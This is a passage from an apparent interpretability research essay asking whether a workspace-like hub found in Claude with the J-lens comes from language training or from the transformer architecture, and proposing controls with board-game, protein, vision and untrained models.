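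The autoencoder features are a better control because the autoencoder learned them without regard to their effect on the output. Kurtosis measures how narrowly a feature's effects focus on a few tokens, not how large the effects are. But a feature with very little effect on the output will probably have a noisy, unfocused readout, so sorting by kurtosis may still favour influential features.

A stricter test would use directions that affect the final layer as strongly as the J-lens vectors do but don't correspond to any token. Researchers could choose directions v for which J_ℓ v is as long as it is when v is a typical J-lens vector. If the J-lens vectors still had a higher gain, their average influence on the output couldn't explain the difference. A study of control models should include this comparison, because the J-lens will select influential directions in a chess model just as it does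 in Claude.

The swap experiments are harder to attribute to selection. The J-lens picks the vector for China because it promotes the word "China", but this alone doesn't explain why the model then gives China's capital in one prompt and its continent in another. Gurnee and colleagues also considered whether a vector such as "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8". If it did, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth, but the intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier. Butlin and colleagues accept that nobody could have predicted all these effects from the definition of the J-lens.

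### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin and his co-authors distinguish three claims that can be confused when people use the word "workspace". The weakest is that the model has a privileged set of representations, which are available for report, reasoning and flexible use. The second is that it has a privileged stream, which is a privileged set unified by something, such as shared mechanisms that control which representations enter and carry them to other parts of the network. The strongest is that it has a workspace in the sense of global workspace theory, which is a privileged stream that also connects specialised modules, has a bottleneck, broadcasts its contents to every module, and selects new contents partly based on its current ones.

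A set of accessible representations can exist without forming a stream. Butlin and his co-authors imagine a case in which some representations are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing. The two groups hardly affect each other, but both would promote tokens, so the J-lens would detect both and make them look like parts of one system.

They think the evidence is strong for a privileged set in Claude and suggestive for a stream. The broadcast heads could be one of the shared mechanisms that a stream requires. But the published scores are averages over many vectors, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space or copy its contents imperfectly.

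Multi-step arithmetic provides some evidence that earlier contents of the J-space shape later ones. When Claude solves (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers. There are also signs that contents compete. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy a sentence while keeping two things in mind. Two concepts appeared together about as often as expected if they were independent. When one of the tasks was a calculation, its answer and the other concept rarely appeared at the same token. Where one was present, the other was present 9% of the time, compared with 29% for a shuffled control. Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified the mechanism that decides what enters the J-space.

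A hub is a privileged set of representations that many parts of the network read and write. Unlike the representations in a stream, they don't have to compete with or influence one another. A chess model could therefore have a hub for facts about the position without anything like a workspace. High MLP gain and successful swaps would be evidence for a hub. Testing whether unrelated facts compete would help determine whether the model also has a stream.

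### Replications

Claude's weights aren't public, but Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of some of these findings on an open-weights model. This makes it less likely that the findings depend on something peculiar to Claude or to Anthropic's code. But the replication also used a language model, so it can't separate the effects of language from those of the architecture.

The J-lens did much worse in an informal test on GPT-2, which is far smaller. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the J-lens did at all eleven layers tested. In GPT-2 medium, it did so at 22 of 23 layers, and at the remaining layer the J-lens ranked the token just one place higher. Averaging over 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference. The J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead.

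This is weaker evidence against a hub than it may seem. Gurnee and colleagues report that in Claude, too, the J-lens predicts the next token less well than the logit lens and the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's output. They designed the J-lens to find concepts that the model uses while computing its output, and the GPT-2 test didn't check for such concepts or swap any of them. The failure to predict later tokens is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens averages over later positions by design.

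The GPT-2 test also exposed two artefacts that could mislead someone studying a small control model. One comes from token frequency. A constant term in GPT-2's output step boosts common tokens (the boost correlates at 0.66 with log token frequency), so a lens that uses this step can score well by predicting commas and spaces. Subtracting the term made both lenses score far worse, although the logit lens still scored better at every layer.

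The other artefact comes from a few coordinates of GPT-2's residual stream that take extreme values whatever the text. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of entries in the averaged Jacobian, the J-lens appeared to win at seven of the eleven layers. But its top guesses across 60 prompts were only nine different tokens, all filler, and the remaining entries came from two of the extreme coordinates. Early positions in a sequence also caused problems. Leaving the first 32 out of the average improved the typical rank of the correct token in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first several tokens brought no meaningful improvement.

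A fairer test in a small model would start from an intermediate result that the model has been shown to compute. Researchers could then check whether the J-lens shows that result, and whether swapping it for another changes the answer as it should. Otherwise, a poor readout could mean either that the model has no hub or that the lens doesn't work on it.

### Measures that need no vocabulary

The J-lens needs output tokens, so it may fail to find a hub whose contents don't correspond to them. Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues looked instead at how parts of a network combine information. Gurnee and colleagues report that this group found a "synergistic core" in the middle layers, with more redundant layers before and after it, and that the group too connects this pattern to global workspace theory.

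Two sources carry redundant information about something if either one alone provides that information, and synergistic information if it takes both. Suppose A and B are independent, fair coin flips and C records whether they match. Neither A nor B alone provides any information about C, but together they determine it, so all the information is synergistic. If A and B were both copies of C, all of it would be redundant. Integrated information decomposition, the method Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues used, applies this distinction to the information that parts of a system carry about its later state.

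The calculation uses only the network's internal activity, so researchers could apply it in the same way to a language model, a chess model and an untrained copy of either. But synergy measures how a network combines information, and a hub must also send that information to many later computations. A middle layer could look synergistic even if only one later computation used the information it combined. A synergistic core therefore suggests where to look for a hub, but researchers would still need tests such as swaps to confirm that many computations use the information there.

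Another test in the paper by Gurnee and colleagues needs input tokens but no J-lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", ending in a country, and replaced the country's input vector with a mixture of the vectors for two countries. They varied the proportions and measured how close each layer's activation was to its activation for either country alone.

In the early layers the activation changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38 it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. J-lens readouts start to make sense at the same depth, so the lens alone can't be responsible for the boundary. The same test would work with two chess moves or two amino acids, but an abrupt switch would only show that the network had settled on one interpretation of its input, not how many later computations use that interpretation.

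## Adapting the measures to models that do not output words

The J-lens finds one direction for each token a model can output. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens, so researchers have many candidate directions for a hub. A protein or board-game model may have only a few dozen. With so few, several tests that work on Claude stop working or their results mean something different.

### When the vocabulary is smaller than the stream

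If a model has V tokens and its residual stream has d dimensions, the J-lens vectors span at most V of those dimensions. (Only V − 1 affect the model's predictions, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.)

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), it has eight layers and a residual stream of width 512. The game starts with discs on four of the board's 64 squares, which leaves 60 possible moves, and a padding token brings the vocabulary to 61. ESM-2 is a family of models from Meta that predict masked amino acids in protein sequences. The version with 650 million parameters has a width of 1,280 and a vocabulary of 33 tokens, 20 of which are the standard amino acids. The table compares these models with two language models.

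| Model | Tokens | Width of stream | Most of the stream that J-lens vectors can span | 25 tokens as a share of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 50,257 | 768 | 100% | 0.05% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 4,096 | 100% | 0.02% |
| Othello-GPT | 61 | 512 | 11.9% | 41% |
| ESM-2 (650M) | 33 | 1,280 | 2.6% | 76% |

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space with a sparsity condition that allows at most 25 vectors at a time. In GPT-2 this is a tiny fraction of the available vectors, but in ESM-2 it would be enough to include all 20 amino acids at once. The J-space of ESM-2 is therefore not sparse in any useful sense, and it lies within a low-dimensional subspace of the residual stream.

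The capacity estimates have the same problem. ESM-2 has 33 tokens, so it can't have more than 33 active J-lens vectors, whatever it represents. A small vocabulary also puts a lower limit on some statistics. Removing the broadcast heads from Claude left 67% of the top 25 tokens in place. In ESM-2, any two lists of 25 tokens must share at least 17, so the same measure couldn't fall below 68% even if the ablation destroyed the readout. A rank correlation over the whole vocabulary would be a better measure.

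Explained variance also needs a correction for chance. On average, a random vector in Othello-GPT's residual stream has about 12% of its squared length in the span of the 61 J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues subtract the variance explained by the same number of random directions, and this correction matters much more when the vocabulary is small.

The more serious difficulty is that the lens can only describe internal states using tokens the model can output, and most of the intermediate results that a hub would carry in these models have no token. In Claude's reasoning, the intermediate result "spider" was also a token. Othello-GPT has a token for playing on d3 but none for "there is a white disc on d3", and ESM-2 has a token for leucine but none for "this part of the protein is buried".

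The lens might still detect such a fact through its effect on the moves, but averaging makes this harder. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026) showed that the averaged Jacobian's response to a direction is the product of three numbers: the average size of the direction's effect, the consistency of that effect across later positions, and its consistency across contexts. Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1. A direction with an effect of 10 and consistencies of 0.9 across positions and 0.1 across contexts gets a response of 0.9. A direction with an effect of 2 and consistencies of 0.9 across both gets 1.62, so it looks more important.

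Facts about a board probably have low consistency across contexts, because a white disc on d3 makes different moves legal in different board positions. Their effects may also reverse from one move to the next as the players alternate, in which case averaging over later positions in the sequence would cancel them. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that could help, which multiply the effect at each later position by a wave before averaging. At the highest frequency, the weights alternate between +1 and −1, so effects that reverse on every move add up. Ostrow and colleagues tried these lenses on a toy task with artificial sequences, and a board-game model would be a natural next test.

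### Other sources of candidate directions

One remedy is to use the J-lens vectors for only 61 of the language model's tokens, to match the size of Othello-GPT's vocabulary. This makes the comparison fairer, but the result will depend on which tokens the researchers choose. In Claude, swapping one country for another nearly always worked and swapping numbers never did, so a lens restricted to numbers would make Claude appear to have no hub. Researchers should draw many subsets and report the spread. They also have to decide whether to match the vocabulary size or the share of the residual stream that the vectors cover, which in Llama would take 488 tokens instead of 61. Because this remedy adds nothing to the control model's lens, both models might appear to have no hub.

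Probes and sparse autoencoders can find directions that don't correspond to any token. *From States to Dynamics* uses both on Othello-GPT. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can supply a direction for "white disc on d3". Researchers can then measure the MLP gain of these directions and try swapping them. But a probe may find information that the model represents but never uses, so probe directions in Othello-GPT could have a lower gain than J-lens vectors in Claude just because researchers chose them differently. Researchers therefore have to use the same method on both models. Autoencoders seem the better choice because researchers don't have to decide in advance which properties to look for.

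A third possibility is to find directions that promote sequences of tokens. Othello-GPT has 3,721 ordered pairs of tokens, more than enough to span its residual stream. The 20 amino acids form only 400 ordered pairs, so ESM-2 would need the 8,000 ordered triples. Researchers would have to compute a new gradient for each sequence, with its earlier tokens in place, because any sum of the single-token vectors stays within the space those vectors span.

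One method for language models doesn't carry over to small vocabularies because it needs many words related to each concept. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) studied models that take both images and text. They represented a concept by a set of related tokens instead of its name alone, and their interventions generally became stronger as the sets grew.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026) applied the J-lens to a language model's written chess reasoning and recovered the name of the upcoming piece about 94% of the time. The lens couldn't read "rook", which that model's tokeniser splits into several tokens, and the paper didn't try it on squares or full moves, which split even further. Comparing a language model with a chess model on the same moves would therefore require a lens that can read sequences of tokens in the language model.

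The last option doesn't use the vocabulary at all. The averaged Jacobian has d rows and d columns however many tokens there are, and a singular value decomposition breaks it into input directions, each with an output direction and a strength. Ostrow and colleagues show that every J-lens vector is a mixture of these input directions:

J-lens vector for token q = Σ σᵢ ⟨uᵢ, w_q⟩ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is an input direction, uᵢ is its output direction, σᵢ is its strength and w_q is the unembedding row for the token. Researchers could skip the mixing and use the strongest input directions as candidates, taking the same proportion of the stream in each model.

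These directions have no labels, so someone would have to work out what they represent. At least 451 of the 512 dimensions in Othello-GPT's final layer have no effect on its token scores, so a strong direction might produce a change there that never affects the output. Computing the Jacobian to a later middle layer instead would mostly avoid this, because the layers after it can still use the whole stream. I expect this version, together with autoencoder features, to give the fairest comparison of MLP gain, though the restricted lens is still useful as a check.

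### Masked models and single-pass models

In a masked protein model, a change at one position can affect the output at both earlier and later positions, so the average has to cover masked positions throughout the sequence. It should leave out unmasked positions, because the model can score well there by copying the input amino acid, and a lens that included those predictions would mostly find directions for copying. ESM-2 also has a small nonlinear network between its last layer and its token scores, so the gradient has to start from the scores.

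An average over all positions can hide differences between types of position when one type is much more common. Huang and Wang found that image positions greatly outnumber text positions in their models, so they averaged each type separately before combining the averages. In a protein of 300 amino acids, most pairs of positions are far apart in the folded structure. Averaging separately over pairs that touch, pairs that are neighbours in the chain and all other pairs would keep the last group from dominating the result. The categorical Jacobian, which researchers use to predict contacts in proteins, keeps every pair of positions separate.

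Some chess networks take in the whole board at once and output a move in a single pass. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, has one position in its transformer for each square and scores 1,858 possible moves, which is more than the width of its stream, so the vocabulary problem disappears. But the network has no later outputs, so every J-lens vector describes an effect on the one move it is choosing. In Claude, effects on later positions help to separate a concept the model is representing from a word it is about to produce. Leela's estimate of who is winning is a partial substitute, because a direction that represents a shared fact about the board should affect both the move and the estimate.

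### A comparison of language and vision models

The lens has already worked on models that do not output words. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, applied it to 45 language, vision and multimodal models. For an image classifier, they replaced the unembedding row for a token with the row of the final matrix that scores a category, such as "elephant", and averaged over the image's patches. They use "J-space" to mean the whole set of J-lens vectors, without the sparsity condition.

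They first asked whether different models arrange their vectors in the same way, with "dog" close to "puppy" and far from "carburetor" in each. Their similarity score is 1 for identical arrangements and about 0 for unrelated ones. For language models from different families, the score rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in the late layers. When they gave the layers random weights but kept the trained unembedding, it was still 0.57. Most of the agreement doesn't depend on what the layers have learned, so reporting only the 0.78 would greatly overstate the contribution of the layers' training.

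Nineteen of the models were image classifiers that learned from photographs and category numbers, with no text. Murphy and Brostow used almost 600 category names to find a rotation that aligned a language model's vectors with a classifier's, then tested it on 120 other names. Adding a category's rotated vector, such as the one for "elephant", to the classifier's activations raised that category's score relative to the rest by an average of 3.1 nats, which multiplies its odds by about 20. Rotating vectors from the classifiers into the language models worked about equally well. The effect was only 20–23% of what the receiving model's own vector achieved, and about two-thirds of the rise in the classifiers was shared by closely related categories.

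The video results are the most relevant to small vocabularies. One group of classifiers chose among only 174 actions, and the widest, V-JEPA 2-L, has a 1,024-dimensional stream. Across this group and another with 400 actions, rotated J-lens vectors made the receiving model choose the intended action on 48–68% of clips, compared with at most 0.2% when the researchers shuffled the pairs used to fit the rotation. J-lens vectors can therefore have specific, predictable effects even when they span a small part of the stream.

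The method did not work for every model. Murphy and Brostow trained a linear classifier on top of DINOv2 and DINOv3, vision models that learn from images without labels. The resulting J-lens vectors agreed less with those of language models than vectors from copies with random layers did (0.140 against 0.174 on a measure of shared nearest neighbours). In CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, the agreement came from the part that processes text.

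Most of the models that agreed were trained end to end to produce words or named categories, and Murphy and Brostow conclude that agreement seems to require this kind of output. V-JEPA 2-L is a partial exception, because its main network was trained without labels and Meta added a classifier with four attention layers afterwards. But Murphy and Brostow compared it only with other video models, so their results don't show whether a better classifier would make DINOv2 agree with language models.

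The comparison shows that a model can develop a similar arrangement of output directions without training on text. Language may still have contributed, because people chose the image categories from WordNet, a database of English words. The study isn't evidence of a hub, because it didn't measure how many parts of a network read these directions, and an image classifier has only one task to use them for. Researchers also couldn't repeat the comparison directly with a language model and a chess model, because it requires outputs that mean the same thing in both.

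### Minimal pairs for chess and proteins

The module measure needs less adaptation because attribution patching requires only two inputs and a choice between two outputs. The main task is finding input pairs that isolate one computation.

For a chess model, the two game records can differ only in the last move. Suppose White's king is on e1, White has knights on c3 and e4, and the lines between these pieces and Black's queen are clear. If the queen moves from d8 to e8, it pins the knight on e4, which can't legally move because that would expose the king. If the queen moves to a5 instead, it pins the knight on c3. The logit difference is the score for a move by the c3 knight minus the score for a move by the e4 knight, and legality alone determines which score should be higher.

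A pair of inputs for tactics could offer White two captures of equal value, with Black's last move defending one piece in the first input and the other piece in the second. A pair for material could leave a rook and a knight undefended and swap their squares in the second input. The swap usually requires changing more than one move, so it is easier to arrange for a network that takes in the board directly.

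These families only make sense if they help the model predict its training data. *From States to Dynamics* reports that Othello-GPT was trained on games in which both players chose legal moves at random. Learning tactics or the value of a position would not have helped it predict those moves. It can be a control for a hub, but any modules it has could only be for different parts of working out which moves are legal.

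For proteins, researchers could test contacts by hiding one of two amino acids that touch in the folded structure. If the visible one is lysine, which has a positive charge, the hidden one may be glutamate, which has a negative charge, and vice versa. Unlike in chess, no rules determine the correct answer for an altered protein, so both versions should occur in natural relatives. To test binding sites, researchers could hide a cysteine that helps hold a zinc ion and compare the model's prediction with its prediction at the same position in a relative that has lost the site.

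Protein family is much harder to isolate. Trypsin and chymotrypsin are related digestive enzymes, and at one important position trypsin has aspartate where chymotrypsin has serine. Hiding that position gives the model a clear choice between two answers, but the enzymes also differ in many other places, and the neurons that attribution patching finds could be responding to any of those differences.

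A small vocabulary also makes it harder to measure which neurons tasks share, because some neurons promote particular outputs and 20 amino acids form only 190 possible pairs of answers. If every contact task were a choice between glutamate and lysine and every binding task a choice between cysteine and serine, tasks within a family would share neurons just because they shared answers. To avoid this, each family should use the same answers in roughly the same proportions.

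### Choosing task families without a brain to copy

When no list of brain networks fixes the families in advance, a researcher who keeps trying groupings until one matches the neurons will find modules in almost anything.

One solution is to define families of tasks by the intermediate results they require. Detecting a pin and detecting a check belong together because both involve tracing lines from an enemy piece to the king, while comparing a rook with a knight belongs to a different family because it requires the values of pieces. Before looking at the model, researchers can write down these requirements and a rival grouping based on surface features, such as the type of piece that moves, the stage of the game or the amino acids near the hidden position. They can then test which grouping better predicts the overlap between neurons. As with the prompts for language models, tasks from the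 same family should share more neurons than tasks from different families, even when their inputs are no more similar.

The strongest control for surface similarity is to keep the input the same and change the question. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) trains a connection between a chess network and a language model using several questions about the same position, including its evaluation, legal moves and best line of play. A chess network on its own can't take questions, but if it outputs both a move and an estimate of who is winning, those two outputs can stand in for two questions about each board. If different neurons matter for the two outputs, the input's subject matter can't explain the difference, although some of the difference may arise only in the last layers, where the outputs separate.

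The language model should go through the same procedure. If its families came from decades of brain research and the chess model's came from one researcher's list, the chess model's modules could look weaker just because the list was worse.

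## Testing the architecture itself: untrained and altered transformers

Researchers can examine the architecture on its own by measuring an untrained transformer, whose weights are random. If its MLP layers already amplified J-lens vectors ten times as much as random directions, as Claude's middle MLP layers do, researchers could explain the gain without referring to training data.

A negative result is less informative, because a random network may lack a structure that it would develop on almost any data. Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues found no synergistic core in randomly initialised networks, which leaves open whether training on chess games would produce one as readily as training on text. Dehaene and colleagues state that a transformer starts without any separation between modules and a workspace, and that the separation appears with training because it helps with flexible planning.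 An untrained baseline can test whether the separation is absent at the start, but not whether it appears with training or why.

### Interpretability scores on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders are a useful source of candidate hub directions when the vocabulary is small, but they also find tidy features in untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its weights before training, and with two copies whose weights they redrew at random to match the mean and variance of each trained matrix. One copy kept the trained token embeddings. As a negative control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so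 that no token had a consistent representation.

A larger language model then wrote descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder and used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text had activated that feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the negative control was near chance. The random models scored relatively poorly at the smallest size, but the gap between them and the trained models narrowed as the models grew.

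The features themselves were very different. In the untrained 6.9B model, one feature responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". These are easy to describe, and an autoencoder can find them because even a random network gives each token a consistent vector. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for a feature that responds equally to eight. It rose with depth in the trained models. In the random models it was generally lower, and later layers didn't have more complex features.

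A high average score therefore shows that the descriptions fit the features, not that training produced those features. Subtracting the untrained model's score, as researchers have done for models of machine code, partly corrects for this. But in Pythia-6.9B the difference would be almost zero, even though training had changed what the features represent. Researchers also need to check whether the two scores come from the same kind of feature.

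The untrained score probably depends on the input data too. Heap and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network scores well on language because a rare word already corresponds to a rare concept, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. If so, language and chess models need separate untrained baselines, each run on its own kind of data.

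The autoencoder also needs a baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. The comparison slightly favours the baselines, since one of them lets each feature direction move until its cosine similarity to the random starting point falls to 0.8, leaving up to 36% of its squared length free to adapt.

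The synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues is harder to dismiss. It used activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. An autoencoder could miss a hub whose contents are individually rare, so researchers shouldn't treat the features it finds as a complete list of candidates.

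### What random layers can compute

Random layers can also do useful computation if their inputs suit them. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the token and position embeddings and the output matrix that scores tokens. The attention and MLP layers kept their random weights. With two layers and a width of 1,024, these models reached 100% accuracy on modular addition, ten-digit addition, checking whether parentheses balance, and retrieving a value stored earlier in the sequence.

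The method did much worse on tasks that require a lot of stored information. At a width of 128, a model with random layers memorised 4.5% of a table of arbitrary associations, compared with 80.5% for a fully trained one. On simple children's stories, a model with random layers and a width of 512 had a loss of 2.64. The fully trained models reached 1.35, and a fully trained model with a width of only 32 did about as well as the 512-wide model with random layers.

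Zhong and Andreas attribute this pattern to the number of dimensions a task needs. The trained embeddings steer activity into a small subspace where the random layers happen to compute the right function. When they trained the embeddings of models with random layers to imitate other small transformers, the error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 32. A hub that holds thousands of concepts seems unlikely to arise this way, though a small one for a simple game might.

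These models also had features that interpretability researchers often take as signs of learned computation. The number embeddings for modular addition formed circles, and attention heads found earlier occurrences of a token much as they do in trained models. Such patterns don't show that training shaped the middle layers. But the models still learned their embeddings from data, and when Zhong and Andreas trained only the output matrix, accuracy on new modular sums was 0.4%.

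*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a random transformer reproduce a kernel estimator, even when its embeddings are random too. A kernel estimator predicts a value by averaging known examples, giving the closest ones more weight. Showing that a random network can be made to compute something therefore reveals little about what it does with ordinary inputs.

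### Baselines for the hub and the modules

To test the hub in the random network, researchers would compute a new J-lens for it, because the trained model's lens describes different layers. Measuring gain there would help show how much of the gain arises just because the J-lens selects influential directions. The comparisons in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* leave this partly open.

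Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the only remaining layer adds three times the first coordinate to itself. The Jacobian multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 1, so a token whose unembedding row is (1, 1) has the J-lens vector (4, 1). When this vector is scaled to length 1, the layer's output has length 12/√17 ≈ 2.9, compared with a median of about 2.1 for random directions. The gain is therefore about 1.4, and it arises because the Jacobian turns the lens vector towards the direction that the layer amplifies.

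The size of this bias depends on how much each layer adds to the stream. Transformers usually start with small weights, so their layers add little and the bias may be much smaller than in a trained model. Heap and colleagues found that their redrawn copies, which kept the scale of the trained weights, resembled trained models more closely than models with their original starting weights did, so a single random baseline is not enough.

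| Baseline | What it keeps | What it would mean if the structure remained |
|---|---|---|
| Original starting weights | The design of the network | The structure needs no training |
| Weights redrawn at random | The mean and variance of each trained matrix | The overall scale of the weights is enough |
| Weights shuffled within each matrix | Every trained value, including the extreme ones | The distribution of values is enough |
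| Shuffled layers with trained embeddings and unembedding | The learned vectors for tokens as well | The middle layers need not have learned anything |

The shuffle has to break the connections between neurons, so researchers need to shuffle the entries of the input and output matrices separately. If they reorder the neurons in an MLP layer, moving each neuron's input and output weights together, the network computes exactly what it did before. The last baseline matters because the token vectors carry information from training, as Murphy and Brostow's comparison with random layers showed.

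For broadcast heads, researchers should compare scores rather than ask whether such heads exist, because every network has a top 1% of heads. A random head scrambles directions, so its label preservation should be near chance. The expected chance score depends on the vocabulary, and is about 0.0002 with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 0.08 with Othello-GPT's 61. Picking the best of many heads raises it further, so the random networks should have the same vocabulary and number of heads as the model they are compared with.

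Neuron overlap needs a different adjustment, because researchers would have to drop nearly every task if they kept only the prompts that an untrained model answered correctly. They can instead give it the prompt pairs that the trained model answered correctly and calculate attribution for the same two answers. Overlap in the untrained model would then come from shared tokens in the prompts and answers, such as the digits in two arithmetic tasks, which makes it a more realistic baseline than randomly selected neurons. For ablation, they would have to measure the change in the logit difference, since an untrained model has no accuracy to lose.

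### Attention sinks and massive activations

Attention sinks show how an architecture can favour a structure that a random network doesn't have. A sink is a token that receives a large share of attention even though it holds little relevant information. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that in most layers of several language models, heads attend heavily to the first few tokens. When those tokens were replaced with line breaks, the models used the line breaks as sinks, so a token's position matters more than its meaning.

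The likely cause is softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Suppose three earlier tokens contain nothing useful for a head, and each gets a score of 0. Softmax gives each a third of the weight, so the head copies irrelevant information into the stream. If there is also a first token with a score of 5, that token gets 98% of the weight and the others get 0.7% each. As long as the head copies almost nothing from the first token, it adds almost nothing to the stream.

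Massive activations often accompany attention sinks. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a handful of residual stream values that can be 100,000 times larger than typical ones, stay nearly constant whatever the input, and usually occur at the first token. Setting them to zero ruined the model's predictions, but fixing them at their average values made almost no difference. They seem to act as constants that help heads attend to the sink, rather than carrying information about the text.

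Vision transformers have similar outliers. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of image patches in DINOv2 had unusually large activations, mostly in plain background areas. DINOv2 learns from images without captions, so language can't be the cause. The outliers appeared only in sufficiently large models, and only after some training. They disappeared when the researchers added spare tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image.

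The strongest evidence for an architectural cause comes from changing how attention weights are computed. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) replaced softmax with a sigmoid. The sigmoid sets each weight separately, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. No sinks emerged in models of up to a billion parameters. When they kept the sigmoid but made the weights add up to 1, the sinks came back.

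Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept softmax but added a gate that can shrink each head's output. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and massive activations became much smaller. So normalisation alone doesn't force a model to develop strong attention sinks. Sinks seem to form when normalisation is combined with the lack of an easier way for heads to keep their output near zero.

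Gu and colleagues also found that attention sinks emerge only after effective training on enough data, and that the training objective and the data affect where they form. Testing only an untrained transformer would have wrongly suggested that architecture was irrelevant. A hub could likewise depend on the architecture but appear only after training.

Sinks can also interfere with the hub measures. Many heads attend to a sink even though it carries almost no information, so counting the heads that attend to a position doesn't show whether it is a hub. The extreme coordinates that distorted the J-lens in GPT-2 look like massive activations. Random networks lack massive activations, so these coordinates could account for part of any difference in gain between a trained model and its random baseline. Researchers should repeat the measurement with those coordinates removed from both networks.

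### Changing the architecture and keeping the data

The converse control trains different architectures on the same data. In an early example, *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) used the activity of language models to predict brain scans of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*. Every untrained model did better than chance, partly because it represented repeated words consistently. An untrained LSTM, a type of recurrent network, did better than the untrained transformers, but the transformers did better after both were trained on the same text. Untrained networks can't replace this control because training can change how architectures rank.

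Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) ran a more tightly matched comparison in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They trained Mamba, RWKV and a transformer with the Pythia design. Mamba and RWKV update a running summary at each token instead of using all the earlier tokens directly. Each model had between 130 and 169 million parameters and used the same tokeniser. They trained six copies of each architecture for 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, using the same text in the same order for all three.

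From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of words in new sentences had a correlation of at least 0.93 between any two of these models, even when their architectures differed. All three also went through similar phases, matching the frequencies of single words first and those of longer phrases later. This is good evidence that the data shape what small language models predict, whichever of these architectures they use.

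But Michaelov and colleagues measured the models' behaviour, not their internal organisation. Across all the models they studied, three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in word probabilities: a word's frequency, the frequency of the phrase it completes, and its similarity in meaning to the context. Two networks could assign similar word probabilities even if only one had a hub. These models have also had so little training that they probably can't do the multi-step reasoning that, in Claude, depends on the hub.

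The researchers released the models, so others could apply the hub measures to them. The J-lens requires only gradients and an output vocabulary, so it should work on all three. Broadcast heads have no direct counterpart in Mamba or RWKV, and the original Mamba design has no separate MLP layers where gain or neuron overlap could be measured. Tests that swap one concept for another would be the fairest comparison, once the models can answer the questions.

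A hub in Mamba would show that attention isn't necessary, but it wouldn't rule out the residual stream as the cause, because Mamba and RWKV layers also add their results to a shared stream. To test the stream, researchers could train a transformer whose stream is split into two halves. Until the final layers, each layer would read and write only one half. If sharing through the stream produces the hub, this model should develop two smaller hubs or duplicate its concepts. It would have to predict text about as well as the ordinary transformer, since otherwise a weaker hub might only mean that the model had learned less.

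## Board-game models as controls

Board games are the simplest replacement for text in a control model. A program can list every legal move and check every prediction. The model receives only the moves, but researchers can reconstruct the exact arrangement of the pieces, whereas nobody can list everything a language model should represent after a page of a novel. Researchers can also generate as many games as they like without human players. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that strong chess engines can judge any position. The small vocabulary makes the outputs easy to check but gives the J-lens few directions.

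Most published work on board-game models supports only the claim that a model's activity represents the board. This is easily confused with two other claims: that many computations use the same representation of the board, and that these representations form a hub with limited capacity.

### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times in a game, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

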